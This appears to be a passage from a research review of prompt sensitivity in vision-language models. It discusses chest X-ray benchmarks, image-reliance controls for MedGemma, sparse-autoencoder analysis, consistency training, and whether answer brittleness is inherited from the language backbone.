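Most of the remaining questions came from MedFrameQA, a medical benchmark. On its 195 usable questions, reordering the images changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer 10% of the time, while repeating the same order changed it 3% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 14% and 10%. The differences amount to about 14 and 8 questions, respectively, so the evidence that image order affects either model's answers is fairly weak.

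### Text shown as a picture

A user can type a question into a chatbot or upload a screenshot of it. Typed text reaches the backbone through the tokenizer, while the screenshot goes through the image encoder. Gupta and Gandelsman cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that several families of VLMs perform differently on matching visual and textual tasks.

Models can answer differently when the same content is given as text or as a picture of text. Consistency scores for this comparison, published in December 2025, ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. The scores don't show which form a model handles better, and they can combine two different failures. A model may misread a word or number in the picture and in effect answer a different question. Or it may read everything correctly and still change its answer, which is closer to prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Researchers can separate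 the two by asking the model to copy out the text in the picture, then comparing answers only where the copy is accurate.

Agreement by chance also depends on how many forms of a question researchers compare. Random guesses among four options match on 25% of questions with two forms, but on about 6% when all three of three forms must agree.

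## Chest X-ray questions: stable answers and use of the image

A VLM that ignores its image can give perfectly stable answers. For example, it might say yes whenever someone asks about fluid around the lungs, however the question is worded and even when the X-ray shows a healthy patient. Several recent studies of chest X-rays therefore measure both whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded and whether it depends on the image.

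SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven maintains a benchmark for this called PSF-Med. Its April 2026 revision has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases. The X-rays come from the public collections MIMIC-CXR (US), PadChest (Spain) and VinDr-CXR (Vietnam). About four fifths of the questions ask whether a finding is present, as in "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs). Across nine medical and general-purpose VLMs, flip rates ranged from 3% to 37%.

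GPT-5-mini checked that each paraphrase was equivalent to its original, and clinicians audited 1,200 pairs. A second model, Claude Haiku, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs. The remaining 6% to 8% is about the same as the share of pairs on which the most stable models change their answers, so some of those changes may be reasonable responses to a question whose meaning changed.

The type of paraphrase matters a great deal:

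| Type of paraphrase | Share of paraphrases | Flip rate per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Different sentence structure | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| Negation | 18.0% | 39.4% |
| Different scope or quantifier | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| More or less specific | 13.3% | 7.2% |

At these rates, negation would account for about half of all flips. Some of those flips may come from ambiguous answers, since a plain "no" to "Is there no effusion?" could mean that there is fluid or that there isn't. The benchmark's filter should remove pairs in which "yes" changes its meaning, but a filter is most likely to miss such pairs when they involve negation.

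### Why two MedGemma models change places

PSF-Med uses MedGemma, Google's family of medical VLMs, to argue that a low flip rate can hide neglect of the image. In the table supporting that argument, the 27-billion-parameter model flips less often than the 4-billion-parameter one (9.4% against 18.2%), but in the main MIMIC-CXR table it flips more often (10.6% against 6.7%).

These numbers depend partly on how flips are counted. In one PSF-Med analysis, the 4B model's flip rate is 4.8% per pair, but 12.4% per question with three paraphrases and 18.2% with five. But the counting method alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. SAIL Lab's leaderboard counts per pair and includes only yes/no questions, and the 27B model again flips less there on MIMIC-CXR, at 6.4% compared with 8.3% for the 4B model.

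Question type is a better explanation. The leaderboard uses 1,539 of the 3,266 MIMIC-CXR questions, and many of the others ask where a finding is or how severe it is. If the main table covers all the questions in proportion, the 27B model must have flipped on about 14% of the remaining questions and the 4B model on about 5%. The PSF-Med software classifies replies as affirmative or negative by looking for words such as "present" and "normal", which makes little sense for a "where" question. A model that writes fuller replies could easily appear to flip. This explanation fits the numbers, but confirming it would require separate results for each question type.

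For yes/no questions, the 27B model is somewhat more stable than the 4B model on MIMIC-CXR, but the two are nearly equal on PadChest, at 13.9% for the 27B and 13.4% for the 4B.

### Blank images and other patients' X-rays

PSF-Med has two controls to test whether a model uses the image. The first, a text-only baseline, replaces the X-ray with a white image and checks whether the answer stays the same. The second replaces the X-ray with another patient's.

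MedGemma-27B gave the same answer with and without the X-ray on 85.0% of questions, compared with 66.4% for the 4B model. Substituting another patient's X-ray changed 20.1% of the 27B model's answers about the presence of a finding and 28.4% of the 4B model's. So the more stable 27B model seems to depend less on the image. It was also slightly more accurate (74.8% against 71.2%), perhaps because it estimates more accurately how common each finding is.

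However, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. Suppose a model answers every question correctly with the image and always answers "yes" without it. Its two sets of answers will match on half of the questions if the correct answer is "yes" for half of them, and on 81% if it is "yes" for 81%, even though the model reads every X-ray correctly.

Swapping images has the same problem, because both patients may lack the finding. SAIL Lab (2026) checked this in later tests with 500 MIMIC-CXR questions. The correct answer stayed the same after 97 of the swaps and changed after 49. For the other 354, the available labels were not enough to determine whether it changed.

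Removing the image does not automatically make a model stable, either. With blank images, MedGemma-4B's flip rate on presence questions was 44.3%, far above its overall rate of 15.6% per question on MIMIC-CXR with the real images. A model becomes stable without the image only if it falls back on a fixed answer, which MedGemma-4B evidently did not do.

Text in the prompt can also make a model rely less on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 MIMIC-CXR cases and replaced each X-ray with one from another study, usually of the same patient. The answer changed in 20.9% of trials, but in only 4.3% when the prompt also included the radiologist's report. Relying on the report is reasonable because it can already answer the question, but the low rate shows that an image may contribute little when the text contains the answer.

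The same thing happens outside medicine. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, next-token probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of samples. On those samples, a simple classifier could still detect the blurring from the image encoder's output with 72% to 79% accuracy, so that output reflected much of the change.

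### Is there a trade-off?

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combine the two tests case by case. They call an answer consistent if it stays the same under every paraphrase, and image-reliant if it changes when they remove the image. That gives four groups:

| | Changes without the image | Same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same under every paraphrase | Ideal | Dangerous |
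| Changes under a paraphrase | Fragile | Worst |

They tested MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, before and after training for consistency. The training method, LoRA, keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. "Targeted" training applied this correction to five of MedGemma's 34 layers, and "full" training applied it to all of them. The percentages below come from the published counts.

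| Model | Test | Flip rate per question | Same answer without the image | "Dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | MIMIC-CXR | 43% | 55% | 26% |
| MedGemma, targeted | MIMIC-CXR | 20% | 65% | 58% |
| MedGemma, full | MIMIC-CXR | 4% | 81% | 79% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | MIMIC-CXR | 31% | 79% | 65% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | MIMIC-CXR | 22% | 68% | 56% |
| MedGemma, original | PadChest | 82% | 43% | 9% |
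| MedGemma, targeted | PadChest | 44% | 72% | 54% |
| MedGemma, full | PadChest | 24% | 79% | 61% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | PadChest | 2% | 99% | 98% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | PadChest | 25% | 65% | 45% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the "Dangerous" share, and call this a consistency–safety paradox. Part of that correlation follows from the definition of "Dangerous", which includes only consistent answers. A model that flips on 82% of questions therefore can't have a "Dangerous" share above 18%.

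A fairer comparison uses all the answers that stay the same without the image, whether or not they are consistent. The correlation is then about −0.83, which is still strong. But it depends heavily on two PadChest results, those for the original MedGemma and the original LLaVA-Rad, and weakens to about −0.49 without them. The ten results also come from only two model families.

The original LLaVA-Rad result on PadChest arose because the model almost always answers yes. On the leaderboard, it answered yes to more than 98% of the original PadChest questions, and its 82.6% accuracy in *Consistent but Dangerous* is about what a model would get by always answering yes. The result is a good example of how stability can mislead, but it is weak evidence on whether improving stability makes a model use the image less.

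The rest of the PadChest results probably don't represent ordinary PadChest questions. When the original MedGemma's answer depended on the image, it was almost always wrong, with an accuracy of 6.2% in the "Ideal" group and 0.2% in the "Fragile" group. The questions had only two possible answers, so when an image-dependent answer was wrong, the answer without the image must have been right. Across the four groups, MedGemma would have scored about 98% without the X-rays, compared with 42% with them. Always saying yes would score only 81%, so the wording of the questions would have to reveal nearly every answer. The 861 cases came from what the researchers call a "flip bank", which suggests that they selected cases where answers had flipped.

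That leaves MIMIC-CXR, with 98 questions for MedGemma and 78 for LLaVA-Rad. MedGemma fits the claimed trade-off well, because its answers depended less on the image at each step of consistency training. But training made LLaVA-Rad both more stable and more dependent on the image, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with a "Dangerous" share above 50%. On their PadChest cases, where 81% of the correct answers are yes, this rule would flag even a model that answers every question correctly with the image, if it guesses yes without one. In one of their other checks, the image changed the model's probabilities much less in the "Dangerous" group than in the "Ideal" group, so the label does carry some information about image use. But it is more useful for deciding when to test further than for judging a single answer.

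Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found that answers tend to flip when the model is nearly undecided. In about 71% of pairs where one MedGemma answer flips and the other doesn't, the model is more uncertain about the one that flips. A filter that rejects uncertain answers could therefore catch some flips, but it would let through most of the "Dangerous" answers in the other study, because those were mostly confident.

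### Current models on the hardest questions

In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested newer general-purpose models on the 500 hardest yes/no questions from each collection. The resulting rates aren't comparable with those from the full benchmark. The table adds results from the text-only baseline. VinDr-CXR needs a separate column because every correct answer in that set is yes, so accuracy there is the share of findings that the model detected.

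| Model | Flip rate per pair, all sets | MIMIC-CXR accuracy, with / without image | PadChest accuracy, with / without image | VinDr-CXR findings detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.7% | 67% / 43% | 77% / 68% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.9% | 68% / 55% | 80% / 83% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 8.4% | 61% / 59% | 72% / 82% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 9.5% | 63% / 63% | 72% / 73% | 33% |
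| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 71% / 44% | 88% / 63% | 36% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest flip rate, at 11.1%, but SAIL Lab published no image controls for it.

The models with the lowest flip rates on VinDr-CXR detected the fewest findings. Ranking models by raw flip rate favors those that usually answer no. GPT-5-mini flipped on only 5.1% of pairs, compared with 17.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered no to 96% of the questions. If the two answers in each pair were unrelated, but each model said yes just as often, they would differ on about 8% of pairs for GPT-5-mini and 46% for Sol. After correcting for chance, consistency is roughly 0.36 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Sol, so Sol is more consistent.

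GPT-5-mini may have another advantage, because it also judged which paraphrases were equivalent. A pair that it reads as having different meanings would be less likely to enter the test. Kimi K3's low rate may also make it look better than it is, because SAIL Lab excluded about 10% of its replies on MIMIC-CXR. Those replies were unreadable because the model's reasoning used up the token limit.

Some of the flips are noise. When SAIL Lab gave GPT-5-mini the same MIMIC-CXR questions again, 7.5% of its answers changed, compared with 11.2% of answers to paraphrases. On PadChest the figures were 2.0% and 2.4%. The other models in the table had no repeat test, so their noise is unknown.

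Accuracy is a better guide to useful image reading than the flip rate. Removing the X-rays cut Sol's accuracy by about 25 points on both MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. Claude Opus 5 did about as well without them on MIMIC-CXR, and with thinking off it did 10 points better without them on PadChest. The images still influenced Claude's answers, since another patient's X-ray lowered its accuracy on PadChest by about 14 points with thinking on or off. But on these hard questions, the images gave it no advantage over general knowledge. The 500 PadChest questions have only 47 distinct wordings, so knowing which findings are common may be enough to answer many of them.

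### A feature at layer 17

The PSF-Med team also looked inside MedGemma-4B for a cause of its flips, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector *h* as a sum of directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i$ is how active it is. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, but only about 77 are active for a typical token. Researchers can often connect a feature with something recognisable in the text, which is rarely possible with the raw numbers in *h*.

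Google DeepMind trained the autoencoder on an ordinary Gemma model as part of Gemma Scope 2, a set that covers Gemma 3 models despite the number in its name. MedGemma-4B is also based on Gemma 3. *Consistent but Dangerous* describes it as based on Gemma 2, but this appears to be a mistake, since Gemma 2 never had a 4B version.

The medical training could still have changed the model too much for the autoencoder to work. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested this and found that the autoencoder reproduced 99.7% of the variance in MedGemma's vectors on both medical and general prompts. This is reassuring, but a few very large values can dominate the variance, so the autoencoder could still miss the details that decide a yes/no answer if those details are small.

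The team collected 158 cases in which MedGemma gave opposite answers to two very similar questions about the same X-ray. In one case, "Is there pleural effusion?" got a clear yes, with a margin of 8.75 (the score for yes minus the score for no), while "Is pleural fluid present?" got a weak no, with a margin of −0.625. Between the two questions, feature 3818 at layer 17, halfway through the model, went from 0 to 268.

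To test whether the feature caused the flip, the researchers subtracted its change from the paraphrase's vector and let the model finish its calculation:

$$h' = h_{\text{para}} - (f_{\text{para}} - f_{\text{orig}})\, d$$

The margin rose to 2.0, so the answer returned to yes. This recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 points lost, or 28%. Across all 158 cases, the same procedure recovered 45% of the lost margin on average and reversed 23 flips, or 15%. The share of flips reversed is smaller because an answer changes back only when its margin crosses zero. If a paraphrase moves the margin from 2 to −3, recovering 45% of the loss still leaves it at −0.75.

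The feature contributes to some flips, but so do others. Suppressing any one of five features, including this one, reduced the flip rate by 18% to 31%.

It's also unclear what the feature represents. The PSF-Med team describes it as a response to formal clinical language and reports an activity of at most 50 for "Does this show X?". In the LoRA study, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 296 for the same wording and concluded that the feature separates questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. Neither description explains the example above, in which both questions ask about presence and neither is casual.

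Clamping the feature to zero on every prompt lowered MedGemma-4B's flip rate per question on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8% and its accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. The share of answers that stayed the same without the image also fell, from 66.4% to 63.1%, and swapping in another patient's X-ray changed slightly more answers than before. These changes are small, but they go against the claimed trade-off, because the model became more stable and a little more dependent on the image. Clamping a different feature with similar activity had almost no effect. The feature's location in the language backbone is also evidence about where the sensitivity comes from.

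A much simpler remedy, rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", lowered the flip rate to 12.4%, and using both remedies lowered it to 9.2%. Rewriting should have worked far better, because two questions that become the same sentence can get different answers only if the model's output varies by chance. The software failed to recognise a finding in 12% of questions and left those unchanged, but this seems too few to explain the remaining flips, so it may also have rewritten the two questions in some pairs differently.

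### Training for stable answers

In their first attempt at consistency training, Sadanandan and Behzadan rewarded MedGemma only for giving paraphrases the same probabilities, and it learned to answer "Yes" to everything. The training objective in *Consistent but Dangerous* also has no term for correct answers, which may help explain why MedGemma came to depend less on the image.

Adding a reward for correct answers prevented the collapse. On 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. On 250 PadChest questions with balanced answers, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on a balanced test, so the trained model wasn't doing that.

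The researchers trained layers 15 to 19 because feature 3818 is at layer 17. Training layers 0 to 10 instead made the margins even more stable, so the feature's layer was not the best place to intervene.

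## Whether the brittleness comes from the language model

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that VLMs "inherit" prompt sensitivity from language models. This could mean any of three things:

1. VLMs and text-only models react to rewording in similar ways (resemblance).
2. A more sensitive backbone makes a more sensitive VLM (correlation).
3. The weights that a VLM takes over from its language model make its answers change (causation).

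There is good evidence that language models and vision-language models are brittle in similar ways. When the prompt changes, both change many individual answers while their average accuracy barely moves. Both are also sensitive to the order of the answer options, and simple corrections for option order work poorly in both. But these similarities are only weak evidence that the brittleness comes from the language model, because developers rarely train either kind of model to answer equivalent prompts the same way, so each could have developed the weakness independently.

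*PARC* tested only VLMs, even in its supplement, so it can't show that they inherited their brittleness from their language models. Its main parallel is that rewording the question and harmlessly altering the picture had similar effects on VLMs. Altering the picture leaves the wording unchanged, so this similarity suggests that VLMs are unstable in general but doesn't show that the instability comes from the language model.

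### Where a rewording can act

In a model like LLaVA, the image encoder and connector never receive the question. They produce the same vectors for "Which animal has longer fur?" and "State which animal has longer fur", so any difference between the two answers must arise in the language model. A few designs, such as InstructBLIP, also pass the question to the connector.

In that sense the brittleness comes from the language model. But developers have usually retrained the backbone since it was a text-only model, so the sensitivity may have arisen during the retraining. The image vectors don't change with the wording, but they also affect whether an answer flips because they help set the margin between the options (the score for "A" minus the score for "B").

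Suppose a rewording lowers the margin by 1. If the encoder captures the picture clearly and the margin starts at 3, it falls to 2 and the answer stays the same. If the encoder misses a detail and the margin starts at 0.5, it falls to −0.5 and the answer flips. The backbone reacts equally strongly in both cases, so a better image encoder could lower a VLM's flip rate without making its backbone less sensitive to wording.

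### Same recipe, different backbone

The best evidence of correlation would come from VLMs that differ only in their language model. Schmalfuss and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their tables include the data for one. They tested two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.6, one built on Vicuna and the other on Mistral. The table shows chance-corrected consistency, averaged over all the changes in *PARC*.

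| Dataset | Vicuna version | Mistral version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 0.54 | 0.56 | +0.02 |
| MIT-Attributes | 0.34 | 0.56 | +0.22 |
| VAW-States | 0.41 | 0.48 | +0.07 |
| VAW-Attributes | 0.53 | 0.62 | +0.09 |
| NYU-Depth V2 | 0.36 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Fashionpedia | 0.14 | 0.59 | +0.45 |
| MMBench | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.54 | +0.12 |

The Mistral version looks clearly more stable on average, but about four fifths of the difference comes from two datasets with just over 110 questions each. Across the other five datasets, the gap is only 0.03. Unreadable answers don't explain the overall difference, because each model's accuracy barely changed when the researchers took the option with the highest internal score as its answer.

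Vicuna alone doesn't explain the low Fashionpedia score either. The 13B version of LLaVA-1.6, built on a larger Vicuna, scored 0.54 on that dataset, and LLaVA-1.5 7B, which also uses Vicuna, scored 0.42.

Only three of the 11 changes are rewordings, so these averages also measure much more than prompt sensitivity. A backbone that understands "not" or "less" better will score higher. If the whole Fashionpedia gap came from the rewordings, the two models would have to differ on them by 0.45 × 11/3 = 1.65, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1, so much of the gap must come from the other changes.

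For the correlation claim to hold, Mistral must also have been less sensitive than Vicuna before either became part of a VLM. *Look at the Text* hints at this, since it found that Mistral 7B's written answers varied less than Llama 2 7B's when the options were reordered, and Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama. But with only two backbones, the sensitivity rankings of the language models and their VLMs would match half the time by chance.

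The option-order study by Zong and colleagues includes a similar pair, two versions of the VLM Otter, one built on Llama and the other on MPT. But the study can't show whether the brittleness comes from the language model, because the text-only models and the VLMs took different tests.

### Apparently the same backbone, different recipe

Three of the largest models in *PARC* allow the opposite comparison. Schmalfuss and colleagues list a language model of 34.4 billion parameters for each, so all three probably use the same one, but the paper doesn't name it. The scores in the table are again chance-corrected averages over all changes.

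| | LLaVA-1.6 34B | Cambrian 34B | InternVL2 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1.6 million | 9.5 million | probably over 50 million |
| Consistency | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Certainty | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

If the backbone really is the same, something else raised InternVL2's consistency by 0.07 to 0.08. It could be the amount of training data, although Cambrian had about six times as much as LLaVA-1.6 and was hardly more consistent. It could also be the image encoder. InternVL2's encoder and connector have about 5.7 billion parameters (the total size minus the backbone), compared with 0.3 billion for LLaVA-1.6's. A better encoder might produce larger margins, but InternVL2 was no more certain of its answers than LLaVA-1.6, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

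Further training can affect consistency even when the encoder stays the same. Qwen-VL scored 0.14 for consistency, while its chat version, which was further trained on instructions, scored 0.37. Some of that gain is probably just better formatting. Qwen-VL's accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.27 when the researchers read the answer from its internal scores, which removed the chat version's advantage in accuracy.

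The gap between the two 7B backbones (0.12) is similar in size to the gap among the three large models (0.08), and both averages mix rewording with other changes. These results don't show whether the backbone or the recipe matters more.

Schmalfuss and colleagues' own preferred explanation, training data, doesn't fit well with inheritance. They didn't consider how sensitive each backbone was to begin with.

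They also thought resolution was an unlikely explanation, because model families differed just as much when only the text changed. But a sharper image can widen the margin between two options, so that rewording the question is less likely to change the answer. Their check therefore doesn't rule out resolution or the image encoder.

### Sensitivity without a language-model backbone

Contrastive models such as CLIP have a text encoder, usually trained together with the image encoder, but no language-model backbone. If paraphrasing a prompt also changes these models' outputs, a large language model can't be the only possible source of the brittleness.

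Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested nine contrastive models on 40,000 photographs with five captions each. He generated paraphrases by adding phrases such as "a photo of", replacing words with synonyms or rearranging the sentence, and measured the average change in the similarity score *s* between image *I* and caption *c*:

$$E = \text{mean}\,|s(I, c) - s(I, c')|$$

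The typical change in score from paraphrasing a caption ranged from 0.005 for EVA02-CLIP to 0.058 for one version of SigLIP. Models can spread their scores over different ranges, so a comparison within each model is more informative. Lee also made captions wrong by changing an object, colour or number. This lowered EVA02-CLIP's score by 0.030 on average, about six times the typical effect of a paraphrase. It lowered the smallest CLIP model's score by 0.024, only three times the effect of a paraphrase on that model.

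The results for SigLIP are harder to believe. Its two base versions scored the wrong caption above the right one slightly more than half the time, even when the caption named the wrong object. A model that classifies pictures well shouldn't do that. Lee attributes the problem to SigLIP's training objective, but the large SigLIP model had a paraphrase effect of only 0.013. A fault in how the test prepared the text for these models could also explain the result.

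A small change in score matters if it changes which pictures a search returns. *PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to rank pictures of people by how well they matched a caption, then repeated the search with an equivalent caption. When a language model reworded the whole caption, the two searches shared about 64% of their top 100 pictures. The overlap was 89% when "an image of" became "a picture of", and 63% to 74% when synonyms replaced descriptions such as "young" or "female", although some of those synonyms may have changed the meaning slightly.

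Schlegel and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the complete rankings (0.02 to 0.04). These correlations are harder to trust than the high overlaps at the top, and the two results fit together poorly because two unrelated rankings of many thousands of pictures would share almost none of their first 100.

Systems that answer questions about pictures had a similar problem before developers built them on large language models. In 2019, Shah and colleagues released VQA-Rephrasings, a dataset for testing whether such systems answer reworded questions consistently.

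The CLIP results show that a network can become sensitive to wording without a language-model backbone. This makes the resemblance between VLMs and language models even weaker evidence that VLMs inherit their sensitivity from the language model. It doesn't follow that VLMs get their sensitivity from CLIP, since LLaVA leaves out CLIP's text encoder and CLIP's sensitivity to paraphrases therefore can't carry over.

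### How wording and image meet in the backbone

Experiments on a VLM's internals can show how rewording a prompt might affect the model's use of a picture. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found two routes by which visual information reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. On the direct route, the last position reads the image vectors. On the text-mediated route, the backbone first copies visual information into the vectors for the question's words, and the last position reads it from there.

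They used activation patching on pairs of pictures that had the same question but different answers. For example, they ran the model on a picture with a circle on the left, then replaced the vectors for the question's words with those from a run in which the circle was on the right. If the answer changed to "right", the model must have been getting the position from those vectors. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer matched the substituted vectors and not the image.

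| Task | Simple shapes | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

On text-mediated tasks, the question's words carry the visual information, so rewording the question could change how accurately they carry it. If so, rewording should cause more flips on questions about relative position than on questions that only ask the model to name an object. Salazar and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they patched only pairs of pictures for which the model had already answered correctly.

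They repeated the experiment with paraphrased questions and found that the main route for each task stayed the same, though individual questions were less stable. With simple shapes, the model followed the image in 2.0% of cases when the prompt was "Where is the circle in relation to the square?" and in 13.5% when it was "State the position of the circle relative to the square". If both tests used the same 200 pairs, the model changed route on at least 23 of them.

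Listing the possible answers had a larger effect. The model used the direct route when asked an open question about an object's identity, but when the prompt named the allowed answers, a substantial part of the information travelled through the text. Most studies of prompt sensitivity use multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate how much VLMs depend on the wording in open conversation.

The study also shows why removing a component can be a misleading test of whether it causes flips. Patching showed that the model normally relied on the direct route to name objects, yet blocking that route barely affected accuracy because the model switched to the other one. Similarly, if disabling part of a backbone doesn't change the flip rate, that part may still normally cause flips, since another part might have taken over.

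Salazar and colleagues found similar routes in other VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5. But they didn't test the language models those VLMs were built on, so the study helps explain how sensitivity could arise in a VLM without showing that it existed before the image training. The layer-17 feature in MedGemma comes closer to showing this, because researchers found it with an autoencoder trained on an ordinary Gemma model, but they didn't test whether the feature also flips the ordinary model's answers.

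### When the text suggests its own answer

A backbone also brings expectations about which words usually go together. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs to complete captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text suggests volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

To measure how strongly the text favours a wrong word, Fang and colleagues ran each VLM without the picture. If *ŵ* is the word the model then predicts and *g* is the correct word, the strength of the expectation is

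$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text})}{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text}) + P(g \mid \text{text})}$$

For example, probabilities of 0.60 for "volleyball" and 0.02 for "soccer" would give a score of 0.97. Across 2,839 captions, all five models gave more wrong answers when the expectation was stronger.

A high score made less difference when the models had clearly understood the picture. Fang and colleagues asked separate questions, such as "Are the women playing soccer?", and selected the cases in which a model answered all of them correctly. In those cases, accuracy on the original caption was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the score was 0.99 or higher. Each of the five differences is small enough to be due to chance, though all are in the same direction.

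The researchers then reworded captions to weaken the expectation. For example, they changed "a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her" to "a mushroom that a woman is holding in front of her". Some of these changes altered the model's final answer, even though the model still answered the separate questions about the picture correctly. A believable cause of prompt sensitivity is that a small change in wording makes a different word seem likely, and that expectation outweighs the evidence in the picture.

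Fang and colleagues selected the 500 pairs to show that this can happen, so the pairs don't show how common it is. They also note that the new wording itself could have contributed to the changed answers.

They describe the expectation as coming from the language model, but their measurements can't establish this because they tested the finished VLM without a picture instead of testing the original language model. The VLM may have learned from millions of image captions that women on beaches play volleyball, in which case the expectation comes from the image training. Running the original language model on the same captions would help separate the two explanations.

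### Comparing a VLM with one of its parts

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for a visual bias. Many image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely mainly on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) compared 11 VLMs with the image encoders inside them on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an elephant's outline filled with the texture of bottles. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture.

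| VLM | VLM's shape bias minus encoder's, in points | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +1.5 | 76.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | −3.9 | 67.1% |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | +1.8 | 73.7% |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna | +7.4 | 78.7% |
| Emu2-Chat | −9.5 | 61.0% |

All 11 VLMs stayed within ten points of their encoder, so the overall bias largely carried over. But the two versions of InstructBLIP have the same encoder and ended up nearly six points apart, which suggests that the language model also affected a purely visual preference.

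Error consistency (κ) is the share of pictures that a VLM and its encoder both get right or both get wrong, corrected for chance.

Gavrikov and colleagues take the highest κ, 78.7%, to mean that at least 20% of the VLM's decisions differ from the encoder's. That overstates the difference, because κ is corrected for chance agreement. If the VLM and the encoder were each right on half of the pictures, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a κ of 78.7% would mean that they agreed on about 89% and differed on about 11%.

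The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to test the image encoder by matching pictures to class names, as it can't answer written questions. A study of prompt sensitivity wouldn't have this problem, since a VLM and the language model it was built on can answer the same questions.

### A test that could settle the matter

None of the studies above measures a VLM and its original backbone on the same reworded questions. A convincing test would start with a VLM whose exact backbone is public and compare three conditions:

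1. The original language model answers text-only questions in several equivalent wordings.
2. The VLM answers the same questions in the same wordings, without a picture.
3. The VLM answers from a picture, while the original language model answers from a written description of it.

The difference between the first two conditions would show how image training changed the backbone. The third would show what the picture adds, if the description contains everything needed for the answer. Simple shapes are easy to describe exactly, but Qwen3-VL-4B got all of Salazar and colleagues' shape questions right, so the test would need harder scenes to produce enough flips. Researchers would also need to repeat identical prompts to measure noise, and record the margins to compare questions of similar difficulty.

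Equal flip rates wouldn't be enough to show inheritance, because the two models might flip on different questions. Suppose each flips on 100 of 1,000 questions and 55 of those are the same. Then both flip or both stay stable on 91% of the questions, compared with 82% expected by chance, so κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Even this overlap wouldn't be enough by itself, because unrelated models also tend to flip on the same hard questions, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' results imply. To suggest inheritance, the VLM's overlap with its own backbone would have to be clearly higher than its overlap with other language models of similar accuracy.

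To test for correlation, researchers would train several backbones with each of several recipes. The flip rate for backbone *b* and recipe *r* could then be split into parts:

$$f_{br} = \mu + B_b + R_r + \varepsilon_{br}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *B* the effect of the backbone, *R* the effect of the recipe and ε whatever remains. If sensitivity carries over, backbones with high flip rates on text should also have high values of *B*. Testing this would take more than a handful of backbones, because with four, the correlation between the two would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, while with ten, 0.63 would be enough.

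Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove causation, because sensitive backbones may also be weaker in other ways. The most direct test would be to change the sensitivity of a single backbone. Researchers could train one copy, using text alone, to give the same correct answer to different wordings of a question, and give a second copy the same amount of ordinary training on the same questions. They would then turn both copies into VLMs with the same encoder, data and settings. If the first VLM changed its answers less often than the second when questions about pictures were reworded, without losing accuracy or ignoring the image, the backbone's original sensitivity must have been part of the cause. LLaVA's original recipe used only about 750,000 training examples, so this experiment should be affordable with small models.
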